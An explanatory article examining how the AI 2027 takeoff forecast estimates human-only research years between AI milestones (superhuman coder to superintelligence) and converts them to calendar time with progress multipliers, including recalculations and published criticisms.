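# Rates of algorithmic and hardware progress between AI milestones in takeoff models

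## What does it mean to measure AI progress in years of unaided human research?

A takeoff model is a quantitative forecast of how quickly AI would improve once AI systems can do much of AI research themselves. "Takeoff" is the period from that point until AI far exceeds human ability. Better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. Whether takeoff lasts months or decades depends largely on which effect is stronger.

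One such model accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has AI that matches its best programmers by March 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) takes that date as given and estimates a median of about one year from then to superintelligence.

Forecasters have no past takeoff to extrapolate from. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead split the path into milestones and estimate each step separately, because the steps differ in kind. They expect AI to master implementing experiments (writing, running and monitoring the code) before it masters choosing which ones to run, since coding data are plentiful and it is easier to check whether a program works than whether a research idea was worth trying.

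The estimate for each step starts with the human-only interval, which is the number of years human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without help from AI. Estimating this interval requires exact definitions of the milestones and a way to measure progress when computing power does not grow.

### The milestones of AI 2027

A company reaches the superhuman coder (SC) milestone when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each finishing AI research coding tasks in one-thirtieth of the time the company's best coder would take. The 5% is roughly the share of computing power that Kokotajlo and Lifland project AI companies will use to automate research around that time. They take the number of researchers from a 2025 projection that ignores automation, because otherwise a company could move the milestone by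 firing people.

Lifland gave an equivalent test in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. An AI is an SC if the company would be indifferent between having the AI and having 30 copies of each of its human coders, all working 30 times as fast.

The definition covers only coding, so it doesn't specify how good the first SC would be at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. In *Timelines Forecast*, a companion document that predicts when the SC will arrive, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) guess that its taste would at least match a median frontier researcher's. *Takeoff Forecast* puts it at the 25th percentile. The better the first SC's taste, the less progress is needed to reach the next milestone.

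That milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can do the whole job of the best AI researcher. It again works 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers. Coding is part of research, so an SAR cannot arrive before an SC, but the two could arrive together if coding were the last research skill that AI lacked.

The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) keeps the same speed and number of copies but exceeds the human range in skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland define its lead over the best researcher at a company as twice the gap between that researcher and the company's median one. They measure the gap in the value of a researcher's labor on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. If the best researcher's labor were worth 4 times the median researcher's, the SIAR's would be worth 4 × 4 = 16 times the best researcher's.

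Artificial superintelligence (ASI) extends the same idea to every cognitive task. The unit of measurement is the gap between the best and the median professional in a whole field, which is wider than the gap within a company that hires selectively.

The *AI Futures Model*, published by the same group, the AI Futures Project, in December 2025, starts from a less demanding milestone. Its Automated Coder (AC) can replace a project's entire coding staff but need not match a staff 30 times larger and faster.

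### Better algorithms, better chips, more spending

AI systems improve for three reasons that a takeoff model has to keep separate. Algorithmic progress, which many authors call software progress, happens when researchers find better algorithms and data, so that a given amount of computing power achieves more. Hardware progress happens when engineers design chips that provide more computation per dollar or watt. Companies also spend more, buying more chips and running them for longer.

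Kokotajlo and Lifland use only two categories, "software" and "hardware", and their "hardware" means total computing power, so it combines better chips with bigger budgets. Those two can grow at very different rates. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, has grown 5x a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5x a year over the same period, and chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying the last two rates gives about 5.2x a year, close to the measured growth in training compute, although the periods do not match exactly. On these figures, bigger budgets account for most of the growth in training compute.

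A better algorithm can be used in the next training run almost immediately, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale. This is why Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with no growth in computing hardware or human staff.

### Effective compute and rates of growth

To put better algorithms and more computing power on one scale, forecasters use effective compute. It is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year:

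effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a company trains a new model with 10x the training compute of its old one, using algorithms that are 3x as efficient. Effective compute has risen 30x, meaning the company would have needed 30 times the original training compute to get the same result with the old algorithms.

The efficiency term measures how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the required computing power halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

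Some authors report such a trend as a doubling or halving time and others as a yearly factor. If T is the doubling time in months and g the yearly factor, then

g = 2^(12/T) and T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

If the compute required halves every 8 months, algorithms become 2^(12/8) = 2.83x as efficient each year. Growth of 3x a year is a doubling every 7.6 months. Small differences in months can mean large differences in the yearly factor. The interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time corresponds to yearly factors from about 5.3x down to 1.8x. Some papers give the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, which is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly factor.

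| Trend | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models (Epoch AI) | 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Training cost (Epoch AI) | 3.5x | 6.6 months | 0.54 |
| Growth of 3x a year, for comparison | 3x | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, central estimate (Ho and colleagues) | 2.83x | 8 months | 0.45 |
| Chip performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | 1.49x | 21 months | 0.17 |

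When two trends combine, their yearly growth factors multiply. If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 2.83x a year, effective compute grows about 14x a year, doubling about every three months.

Multiplying in this way simplifies by treating an algorithmic improvement as equally valuable at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with a gain of perhaps 20-fold for training runs as small as 10^16 FLOP.

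### The conditions of the human-only counterfactual

Suppose that OpenBrain has just built an SC and may not use it for research. Its human researchers have to reach an SAR by themselves. Kokotajlo and Lifland set four conditions for this thought experiment:

- The hardware is fixed. Computing power for training and for experiments stays at the level that was available when the company trained the SC.
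- No training run may use more total FLOP than the run that produced the SC.
- The number of human researchers stays the same.
- AI may play only what the authors call a "static role".

The last condition is meant to exclude only AI's contribution to the work that human researchers do now, because AI research without any AI in it would be impossible. Researchers may still run experiments on AI models and use models to generate synthetic training data or to train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs (distillation). They may not let AI propose or rank experiments, write their code or improve the training process.

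The limit on training runs has a large effect. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an SAR requires 10 times the effective compute of an SC, training compute grows 5x a year, and algorithms improve 3x a year. Effective compute then grows 15x a year, and the company reaches an SAR in about ten months. Under the limit, better algorithms must supply the whole factor of 10. That takes about 25 months at 3x a year, assuming researchers could keep up the pace with no new colleagues or chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider a similar case, in which an SAR would need more compute to train than the SC did and has to wait until better algorithms reduce that requirement.

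*Takeoff Forecast* first describes the people doing the work as "humanity", but Lifland, speaking to AXRP, referred to the humans at OpenBrain. Lifland's description fits the rest of the method better. On that reading, a human-only year in the first step is a year of work by OpenBrain with the staff and chips it would have in 2027, not those of a 2025 laboratory.

A year of unaided human research also differs from a year of ordinary AI progress. Lifland and Jurkovic measure some of their gaps in months of progress "at the 2024 rate", which includes the growth of computing power. That rate also includes a little help from AI. Jurkovic guesses that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. A gap of six months at the 2024 rate could therefore be much longer when measured in unaided human research.

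### Why forecasters want this number

A forecaster who guessed the calendar time between two milestones directly would have to answer two questions at once: how hard the step is, and how much AI speeds up the work. The human-only interval isolates the difficulty. A separate quantity, the progress multiplier, describes how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than without it. Lifland's example on AXRP was a step of three human-only years with research running at 5 times the human pace, which takes three-fifths of a year. (The actual forecast lets the multiplier rise during the step.)

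The division works only if both numbers refer to the same stage of research. Lifland gave the extreme case of an AI that would speed up today's research a million times, but is working in a future where algorithms are already close to their limits. It would make very little progress because hardly anything would remain to be found, and unaided humans would make even less. Comparing the AI with humans who face the same remaining problems cancels out the difficulty of those problems, which the human-only interval accounts for separately.

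The split also makes it easier to see where people disagree. Someone who thinks an SAR requires a scientific breakthrough will lengthen the human-only interval, while someone who thinks researchers will mostly be waiting for experiments to finish will lower the multiplier. Both will forecast a slower takeoff, but different evidence would change their minds.

To estimate the multiplier, forecasters can ask working researchers concrete questions, such as how much their progress would slow with a tenth of the computing power. Human-only years are harder to estimate. Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness was that it is hard to know how to ask about them. In December 2025, he and Kokotajlo added a note to *Takeoff Forecast* saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

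No AI laboratory has ever worked under the conditions of the counterfactual. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), a set of rough notes from May 2025, Lifland guessed that the number of frontier AI researchers, adjusted for quality, was growing about 50% a year while training compute grew about 4.5x a year. Over three years, those rates multiply the staff by more than 3 and training compute by about 90. The algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues measured also occurred while training compute was growing rapidly.

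Their data end in 2023 and so largely predate serious help from AI, but more recent data do not. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents is doubling roughly every month. Controlled comparisons have also become difficult. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has struggled to measure how much AI speeds up work because hardly anyone will agree to work without it, according to AXRP's host Daniel Filan, who was then on METR's staff. There is therefore no past period with a fixed staff and fixed hardware in which to count human-only years. Forecasters have to start from rates measured while both were growing and estimate how much slower progress would have been if staff and hardware had stayed fixed.

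## How long would human researchers alone need between one AI milestone and the next?

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers alone would need for each of the three steps from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. The medians rise from a few years to nearly a century, and the ranges widen much faster.

| Step | Median | 80% interval | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years, plus a separate 15% chance of zero | 1.5 to 10 years | Four cases for what the SC might lack |
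| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | Comparison with a step inside the human range |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | Comparison with the step from SAR to SIAR |

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate only the SC-to-SAR interval by considering what the step would involve. They extrapolate the later intervals from it using a rule about how research gets harder, so any error in that estimate carries over and grows.

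### From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher

How long humans would need to build an SAR depends on what the first SC lacks.

| What an SAR would require | Probability | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more: the first SC is an SAR or very close to one | 15% | 0 years | |
| New training that uses no more compute than the SC's | 25% | 2 years | 1 to 4 years |
| New training that uses more compute than the SC's | 30% | about 5 years | 2 to 15 years |
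| A scientific advance | 30% | about 5 years | 2 to 15 years |

The 15% chance of zero reflects how badly people predict which skills will be hard for machines. Tasks people find easy are often hard to automate, and vice versa (Moravec's paradox). Research and coding might be similar enough that an AI trained on one can do the other. Or great scientists and engineers might differ mainly in what they know, while sharing general skills such as making plans and noticing when they are stuck.

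Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 55% chance that the SC lacked the right training. AI companies train coding systems in environments, which are sets of tasks with a way to score each attempt. An SAR would need environments that exercise research skills. The AI might manage a team of SCs that has to replicate a paper or beat the best published result. Trainers could also ask it to predict an experiment's result, or to name the most promising breakthroughs of the past six months, which its training data would not cover.

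The hard part is scoring the answers, because research ideas are harder to check than code. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that some coding tasks are also hard to check, such as writing code that faithfully captures a scientist's intent. Anyone who has built a superhuman coder (SC) has found a way to train for such tasks, and the same method might work for research with some adjustment.

If the new environments use no more compute than the old ones, researchers only have to design, build and test them, which explains the short estimate of one to four years. But an AI might have to practice on much bigger projects to learn research. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine teams of agents working for subjective years, whereas an SC trained on projects of a few months. Since the counterfactual doesn't include a larger training run, the humans would have to wait until better algorithms made that training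 possible with the compute they had. At the 2.83x a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, five years of progress would reduce the compute required about 180-fold, though a laboratory with fixed staff and hardware would probably manage less.

The remaining 30% covers problems that new environments cannot solve. Methods that learn from enormous amounts of data may be enough for an engineer but not for a scientist, who has to learn from a few expensive experiments. In that case, the AI would need a different architecture or learning algorithm. Research might also be so difficult to score that small adjustments would not solve the problem.

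Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a barrier to building a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would take years to overcome, but not decades. Their example is game-playing AI, which by their count took about a decade to get from AlphaGo, which defeated top human players at Go, to EfficientZero, which learns games from far less experience. They add that most barriers that could prevent an SAR in 2027 would also have prevented a superhuman coder (SC), which the forecast assumes already exists. The argument about barriers is reasonable, but the example is weaker because AI laboratories were hiring people and buying chips throughout that decade. The same advances would presumably have taken longer with a fixed number of staff and chips.

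Kokotajlo and Lifland approximate the three nonzero cases with a single lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that becomes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It has a median of about 4 years and a 90th percentile of 10. Mixing the cases directly gives the same median but a 90th percentile of about 13 years. With the 15% chance of zero included, the overall median is 3.4 years. The document gives two conflicting 90th percentiles, 10 years in the summary and 20 in a later passage. The larger figure matters because the estimate for the next interval depends on it.

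### From superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher

An SIAR is better than any human researcher, so there is no human example to compare it with. Kokotajlo and Lifland start from an automated median researcher, an AI as good as the median human researcher at OpenBrain, and ask how much work it would take to get from there to an SAR. They then extend that trend to an SIAR.

The extension assumes a form of diminishing returns in which the value of the AI's research labor rises by the same factor each time researchers double the total effort that has gone into improving AI algorithms. If the first doubling triples the value, the next one triples it again but takes twice as much work.

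Since the gap from SAR to SIAR is by definition twice as wide as the gap from the automated median researcher to the SAR, crossing it takes twice as many doublings of cumulative effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the world has accumulated 10 years' worth of research when the automated median researcher arrives. If humans need X more years to reach an SAR, then

years from SAR to SIAR = (10 + X) × ((10 + X)/10)² − (10 + X)

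With their median of X = 5, the stock of research grows from 10 years to 15 on the way to the SAR, a factor of 1.5. A gap with twice as many doublings multiplies the stock by 1.5 two more times, to 33.75 years. Subtracting the 15 years already done leaves 18.75, or about 19. If research did not get harder, this gap would take 10 years, so diminishing returns account for nearly half of the estimate.

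The answer is sensitive to both inputs. This table applies the formula to several values of X and replaces the assumed stock of 10 years with 5 or 20:

| Years from automated median researcher to SAR (X) | Stock of 5 years | Stock of 10 years | Stock of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 30 | 19 | 14 |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 38 |
| 25 | 1,050 | 394 | 183 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland give X an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. With a stock of 10 years, the ends of that interval give 2.3 and 394 years for the next step, almost exactly the range from their simulation. The uncertainty grows from 25-fold for X to 170-fold for the next step.

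Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate X by adding zero to three years to the SC-to-SAR interval, to account for the progress between the automated median researcher and the SC. The three years look like a slip, because they are converted from three calendar months of research at 5 times the human pace, which is only 1.25 years. Correcting this would hardly change the median. The choice between 10 and 20 years for the slow end of the SC-to-SAR interval has a much larger effect. With 10 years, X would reach about 13 at the top of its range, and the SAR-to-SIAR interval would reach about 99 years instead of 380.

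The stock of 10 years, described as a "quick estimate", is counted in years of research at the 2025 level, but human-only years are then added to it as if the units were the same. OpenBrain would have more researchers in 2027 than in 2025. If its staff grew by 50% a year, which was Lifland's rough guess for the field, one year of work in 2027 would equal about 2.25 years of work in 2025. Measured in 2027 years, the stock would shrink to about 4.4, and the median interval would rise from 19 years to about 33.

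Another assumption is that returns stay constant through the step, at an r of about 4 when the measured output is the progress multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that r should fall over time but expect the effect to be small on short timescales. However, the length of time seems irrelevant, because returns fall as researchers use up the easier discoveries, and getting to an SIAR uses up the same discoveries whether it takes AI a few months or humans 19 years.

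Kokotajlo and Lifland got the one outside estimate of this interval from forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Assuming an SAR arrives in 2027, three forecasters gave a combined estimate of 11.5 years, with a range of 1.75 to 27. Their median is not far from 19 years given the uncertainty, but they did not take seriously the possibility that it would take centuries.

The FutureSearch forecasters expected a slower takeoff despite their shorter human-only interval. They estimated that the step from SAR to SIAR would take about one calendar year, compared with 0.3 years in *Takeoff Forecast*. Dividing the median human-only interval by the median calendar time is only a rough guide, but it suggests that they expected AI to speed up research about 12-fold over the step, compared with about 60-fold for Kokotajlo and Lifland. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence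 Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) explain that the company is cautious because researchers have to wait weeks or months for experiments before they know what to try next.

For SC to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland report only a calendar-time estimate from FutureSearch. The median of its four forecasters was 0.55 years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's own 0.3. Three or four people answering questions within someone else's framework are a weak check on that framework, because they could disagree about the size of a step but had less opportunity to question whether it was the right one to measure.

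### From superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence

The last interval is measured in "jumps", each the length of the step from SAR to SIAR. Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, complained in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that he could not interpret the original reasoning. One of the *AI 2027* authors replied in the comments that meeting the standard of the whole field instead of one company's staff takes 0.75 jumps, and covering all cognitive tasks instead of only AI research takes 0.5.

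The 0.75 comes from comparing OpenBrain's median researcher with the median machine learning professional in the whole field. If the field's median were as far below OpenBrain's median as OpenBrain's best researcher is above it, the gap between the best and the median would be twice as wide for the field as for the company, and meeting the wider standard would take exactly one more jump. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the field's median is somewhat better than that, so the improvement takes a little less than a jump.

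The 0.5 is a guess about how well skill at AI research transfers to other work. Adding the two gives 1.25 jumps, which the authors raise to 1.5. The reply in the comments explains the increase as an allowance for r falling over time. (*Takeoff Forecast* has r "increasing", which would point the other way and is probably a mistake.)

At the median inputs, the stock of research is 33.75 years when the SIAR arrives, and each jump multiplies the stock by 2.25. A jump and a half therefore multiplies it by 2.25^1.5 = 3.375, to about 114 years. Subtracting the 33.75 years already done leaves about 80 years.

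The simulation nevertheless has a median of 95 years, because it draws X and the number of jumps at random instead of fixing both at their medians. The number of jumps has an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5. This table gives the length of the interval in years for low, median and high values of each:

| Years from automated median researcher to SAR (X) | 0.3 jumps | 1.5 jumps | 7.5 jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
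| 1 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 42 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 80 | 14,700 |
| 25 | 480 | 18,000 | 62 billion |

Draws that combine a high value of one input with a low value of the other pull the median above 80 years. A high X with few jumps gives 480 years, which is 6 times as large, while a low X with many jumps gives 42 years, about half as large. The SAR-to-SIAR interval doesn't have this problem because X is its only uncertain input, so the median of X gives the median interval.

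The same table shows why the tail reaches a million years. The number of jumps is an exponent and X determines its base, so the result is far larger when both are high than when only one is.

Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the 90th percentile is probably too high, though they find it conceivable that progress from better algorithms alone, with no increase in training compute, would be very slow toward the end. The million-year figure is weak evidence of how hard it is to build an ASI, because it results from giving an exponent a 25-fold range. Narrowing that range modestly would remove most of those years. FutureSearch did not contribute an estimate for this step.

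### Research that unaided humans might never complete

An interval of 95 years is longer than electronic computers have existed, and the company in the counterfactual would have the same number of researchers and the same chips throughout. The phrase "a century of human research" may not describe anything meaningful when the result is an AI far beyond human ability.

Kokotajlo and Lifland raise a version of this question when they discuss how high the progress multiplier could go. They expect AI eventually to make discoveries that human civilization never could, just as humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. For those discoveries the multiplier would be infinite, because humans alone would never make them. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are not sure how to handle this, but they suggest treating an enormous multiplier as a loose average over many domains, with AI working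 1,000 times as fast as humans in some and infinitely faster in others.

This can only be a figure of speech, because any average that includes infinity is infinite. It also leaves out the human-only interval, which is infinite too if humans would never make the discovery. Dividing infinity by infinity does not give a calendar time, so a forecaster would have to guess directly how long the AI would take, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

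But the problem arises less often than it first appears, because the humans in the counterfactual only have to build the AI, not match its abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland remark elsewhere that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the top chess programs. Yet people wrote chess programs that could beat every human player. The human-only interval can be finite even for an ability far beyond any human's, as long as people could find the algorithms that produce it.

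It is much more certain that human researchers alone could reach the early milestones than the late ones. An SAR is no more skilled than the best human researcher, and building one would resemble the work AI companies already do. An ASI might depend on ideas that no human would have. The lognormal distribution cannot represent that possibility, because it assigns a finite number of years to every outcome. In practice, its longest intervals also put the milestone out of reach, because even with research running at 2,000 times the human pace, a million human-only years would take 500 calendar years.

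It would be clearer to give "never" its own probability, much as Kokotajlo and Lifland assign 15% to an SC-to-SAR interval of zero.

### Criticism of the intervals

Critics have also challenged how the AI Futures Project predicted the date of the first SC. Those objections hardly affect the intervals, because *Takeoff Forecast* takes the date as given. The date affects the intervals only by changing the stock of past research. If a later SC raised that stock from 10 years to 15, the median time from SAR to SIAR would fall from 19 years to about 16.

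In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman criticizes the intervals themselves. He notes that their medians add up to well over a century, though he concedes that adding medians is not really valid. His main objection is that the estimate is a chain of guesses with few independent checks. If any guess is wrong, the conclusion is wrong too, so it deserves less confidence than any single guess. He still calls the model better than one he could have built, and useful as a framework for updating on new evidence.

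Kokotajlo and Lifland concede much of this. Besides the December 2025 note about intuitive judgment, they explain that each of them chose some of the parameters and that they did not have time to make independent estimates of all of them, though they say both find the overall distributions plausible. Newman's objection is strongest for the later intervals, because readers have no evidence to check for the 0.75 jumps. For SC to SAR, they can at least disagree with one of the four cases and see what changes.

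Newman and the authors also disagreed about how broad the milestones are. He originally argued that AI could not speed up research very much because some activities would be hard to automate and would slow the rest, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that the definitions already rule this out. An SAR has to outperform human researchers even at the tasks where AI is weakest, if those tasks would otherwise slow the research. He thought an SAR would probably have to compete with the best human experts at almost everything except vision.

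Newman accepted the correction in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* and withdrew his objection. But a broader milestone is also harder to reach. The human-only interval has to include the time needed to remove any weaknesses that would keep an SAR from speeding up research. In the comments on his first post, he had called 1.5 to 10 years unreasonably short for such a broadly capable AI. In his follow-up, he says only that he might lengthen his estimates.

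It is unclear exactly what an SAR must be able to do. Lifland told Newman that it covers everything company researchers and engineers currently do to improve AI's research abilities, though he was inclined to leave out data collection and had not put much effort into drawing the boundary. Newman's follow-up lists activities that a focus on experiments could miss, such as designing evaluations, building simulated environments and bringing in experts from fields like health care. He knew of no public attempt to list all the work that goes into a new model. Without such a list, two forecasters can give different intervals just because they have different jobs in mind.

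Lifland doubts that the boundary matters much because he expects AI to acquire the relevant skills around the same time. A coding project that takes a person months is full of vague decisions, and its intermediate results are often as hard to check as those of a research project. An AI that can complete such projects must already have good judgment. If he is right, much of the difficulty comes before the SC, and a short interval from SC to SAR makes sense. Newman further concluded that an SC would have to be close to a general human-level AI, which makes the SC harder to build.

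Forecasters also tend to underestimate how long projects take, a bias known as the planning fallacy. Kokotajlo agreed that this criticism was reasonable to the extent that the forecast resembles a plan. The SC-to-SAR estimate does resemble one, especially where it assumes that engineers will only need to design, build and test new environments. By contrast, one commenter on Newman's first post thought that the intervals were somewhat too long and the progress multipliers too high, and on balance expected a somewhat slower takeoff.

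The half jump from superhuman AI research to every cognitive task drew particular criticism as an important step with little argument behind it. Lifland gave two reasons to think the skills would transfer. An AI that can pursue long projects in many different situations should be able to do so in new fields, and an AI that learns from very little data could quickly pick up the knowledge a field requires. He agreed that *Takeoff Forecast* had not justified the step thoroughly and said the authors "didn't get around to it".

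Newman's later essay *When Decades Become Days* suggests that transfer may not be so easy, because some skills may require experience that a laboratory can't simulate. Google's self-driving car project, Waymo, spent years testing its cars on real roads. Newman describes how many idle cars gathered in a San Francisco parking lot at night and began honking at one another, which Waymo's engineers had evidently not foreseen. An AI might likewise need to run real businesses before it became superhuman at business strategy. Human researchers would have to wait for that experience too, so a realistic human-only interval should include the wait. But faster research would not shorten the wait, so dividing the whole interval by a progress multiplier would make the last step look much quicker than it would be.

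## How does help from AI turn years of research into months?

The median human-only intervals in *Takeoff Forecast* add up to more than a century, yet the forecast has takeoff lasting about a year. The progress multiplier accounts for the difference. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it as the number of weeks a company would need, without any AI newer than 2024 speeding up its work, to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with AI. The definition assumes that the company doesn't add much computing power in either case.

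The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time researchers and AIs spend waiting for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate it at 5 for a superhuman coder (SC), 25 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence (ASI).

### From human-only years to calendar time

AI keeps improving between milestones, so Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise exponentially during each step. They describe this in words and simulate it, but the description is enough to reconstruct a formula.

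Suppose a step takes H human-only years, and the multiplier rises from a to b. When the company has done a fraction x of the work, the multiplier is a(b/a)^x. The next small piece of work, H dx human-only years, takes H dx divided by that multiplier. Adding up all the pieces from x = 0 to x = 1 gives

calendar time = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the step from SC to SAR, this is 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / 1.61 = 0.40 years, or nearly five months.

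| Step | Human-only years (median) | Multiplier | Calendar years, formula | Calendar years, published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The first result is a little high because it ignores the 15% chance of zero. With the overall median of 3.4 human-only years, it falls to 0.34.

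The reconstruction, in which the multiplier rises with the work completed, is probably right. *Takeoff Forecast* describes the multiplier as interpolated "over time", which could mean that it rises steadily with calendar time instead, but that would give 0.19 and 0.11 years for the last two steps, well below the published medians. The code for the companion forecast of when the SC arrives also ties the multiplier to the fraction of the work completed.

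The published 80% interval for the calendar time from SAR to SIAR, 0.04 to 56 years, probably contains a misprint. The formula converts the ends of the human-only interval, 2.3 and 380 years, to 0.04 and 5.9 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's range for the date of the SIAR ends in 2034, which fits an upper end of about six years much better than 56.

Most of the calendar time in a step passes early, while the multiplier is still low. The first half of the work from SC to SAR takes 69% of that step's time. If the SC's multiplier were 2.5 instead of 5, the step would take 0.63 years instead of 0.40. Halving the SAR's multiplier instead would lengthen the step to only 0.52 years. The simulation gives every multiplier a single value, so its ranges for calendar time leave out uncertainty about the multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this as a limitation.

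### Why a superhuman coder gets a multiplier of 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an SC would make the coding part of research about 100 times as fast. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because someone still has to choose the experiments, wait for them and interpret the results. The multiplier of 5 would come mostly from using almost unlimited coding labor to get more out of the same chips.

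The largest gain comes from concentrating chips on the best project. Suppose a company gives that project a fifth of its chips. Giving it all the chips would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because they would often sit idle while the team wrote code. An SC could have the next experiment ready almost as soon as the last one ended, so the project might run 5 times as fast. Since the company would have to neglect other projects, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the overall gain at 1.5x to 3x.

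They also include factors of 1.2 to 2 for running smaller experiments, 1.2 to 2 for catching bugs and stopping failed runs early, and 1.1 to 1.5 for experiments that test more things at once. A factor of 0.8 to 1 allows for blind spots that all copies of the same AI would share. The product is 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10, and they lower the 5.8 to 5.

No survey supports any of these factors. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the result a guess, and they lowered it partly because the same method gives an implausible answer for the next milestone.

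### Three estimates for a superhuman AI researcher

| Method | Multiplier for an SAR | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| List of separate speed-ups | 417 | 130 to 1,900 |
| Answers to narrower questions, combined | 26 | 8 to 139 |
| Interviews about a similar scenario | 24 | 5 to 112 |

The first method starts from the SC's multiplier of 5 and multiplies it by further gains. The largest gains come from better research taste, with a factor of 2 to 8 from having many AIs think about each decision and another factor of 1.5 to 5 from their greater skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland reject the resulting multiplier of 417 because it feels too high.

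Some evidence suggests that such lists exaggerate. In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of frontier AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. They expected overall AI progress to be between 1.5 and 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of about 5. When they separately estimated the gains from sources such as better debugging and smaller experiments, their answers multiplied to about 14. The separate gains probably overlap, since a company that cancels an experiment early, for example, can no longer make it smaller.

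The second method begins with a simpler scenario in which OpenBrain's researchers all work 30 times as fast but have the same chips. Each of them would then have one-thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. To estimate how much that would hurt, Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls:

- In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that 10 times the computing power would make research 1.2 to 2 times as fast.
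- In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median was 1.18 times as fast with 10 times the computing power, and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of it.

Researchers at frontier companies probably depend more on computing power than either group, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lower the 0.6 to 0.4. They extend this to a thirtieth of the computing power and get 22% of the original pace, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7. (The expression in their footnote actually works out to 26%, which would make it nearly 8.)

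The remaining factors account for the differences between these faster humans and SARs. Having 30 times as many of them multiplies the speedup by 3, a figure estimated by brainstorming. Making all of them as good as the best researcher multiplies it by another 2.5. The loss of diversity then roughly halves it, which brings the total speedup to 26.

The 2.5 comes from a survey of eight friends of the authors who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company whose staff were all as good as its best researcher would do research 6.25 times as fast as a company whose staff were all at the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4. A real company already has a mixture of abilities, so they assume that raising everyone to the level of the best researcher gives half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

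The third method doubles the interviewees' figure of 5, because the interviewers asked about all AI progress and about half of that comes from growing training compute. Multiplying the result by the same factor of 2.5 gives about 24.

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 25 because the second and third methods "surprisingly converged". But both methods use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from eight people's answers, so their results aren't independent. The interviewees also imagined copies of every colleague, whereas SARs would mostly be copies of one another, and the third method applies no penalty for that loss of diversity. Applying the second method's penalty would cut the third's result from 24 to about 12.

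The six-person poll also has a large effect. Without the adjustment from 0.6 to 0.4, the first factor in the second method would be 14 instead of 7. Using the answer of the most pessimistic respondent, who expected to work at a fifth of the usual pace with a tenth of the computing power, would lower it to about 3. Halving every multiplier in the forecast would double the time each step takes.

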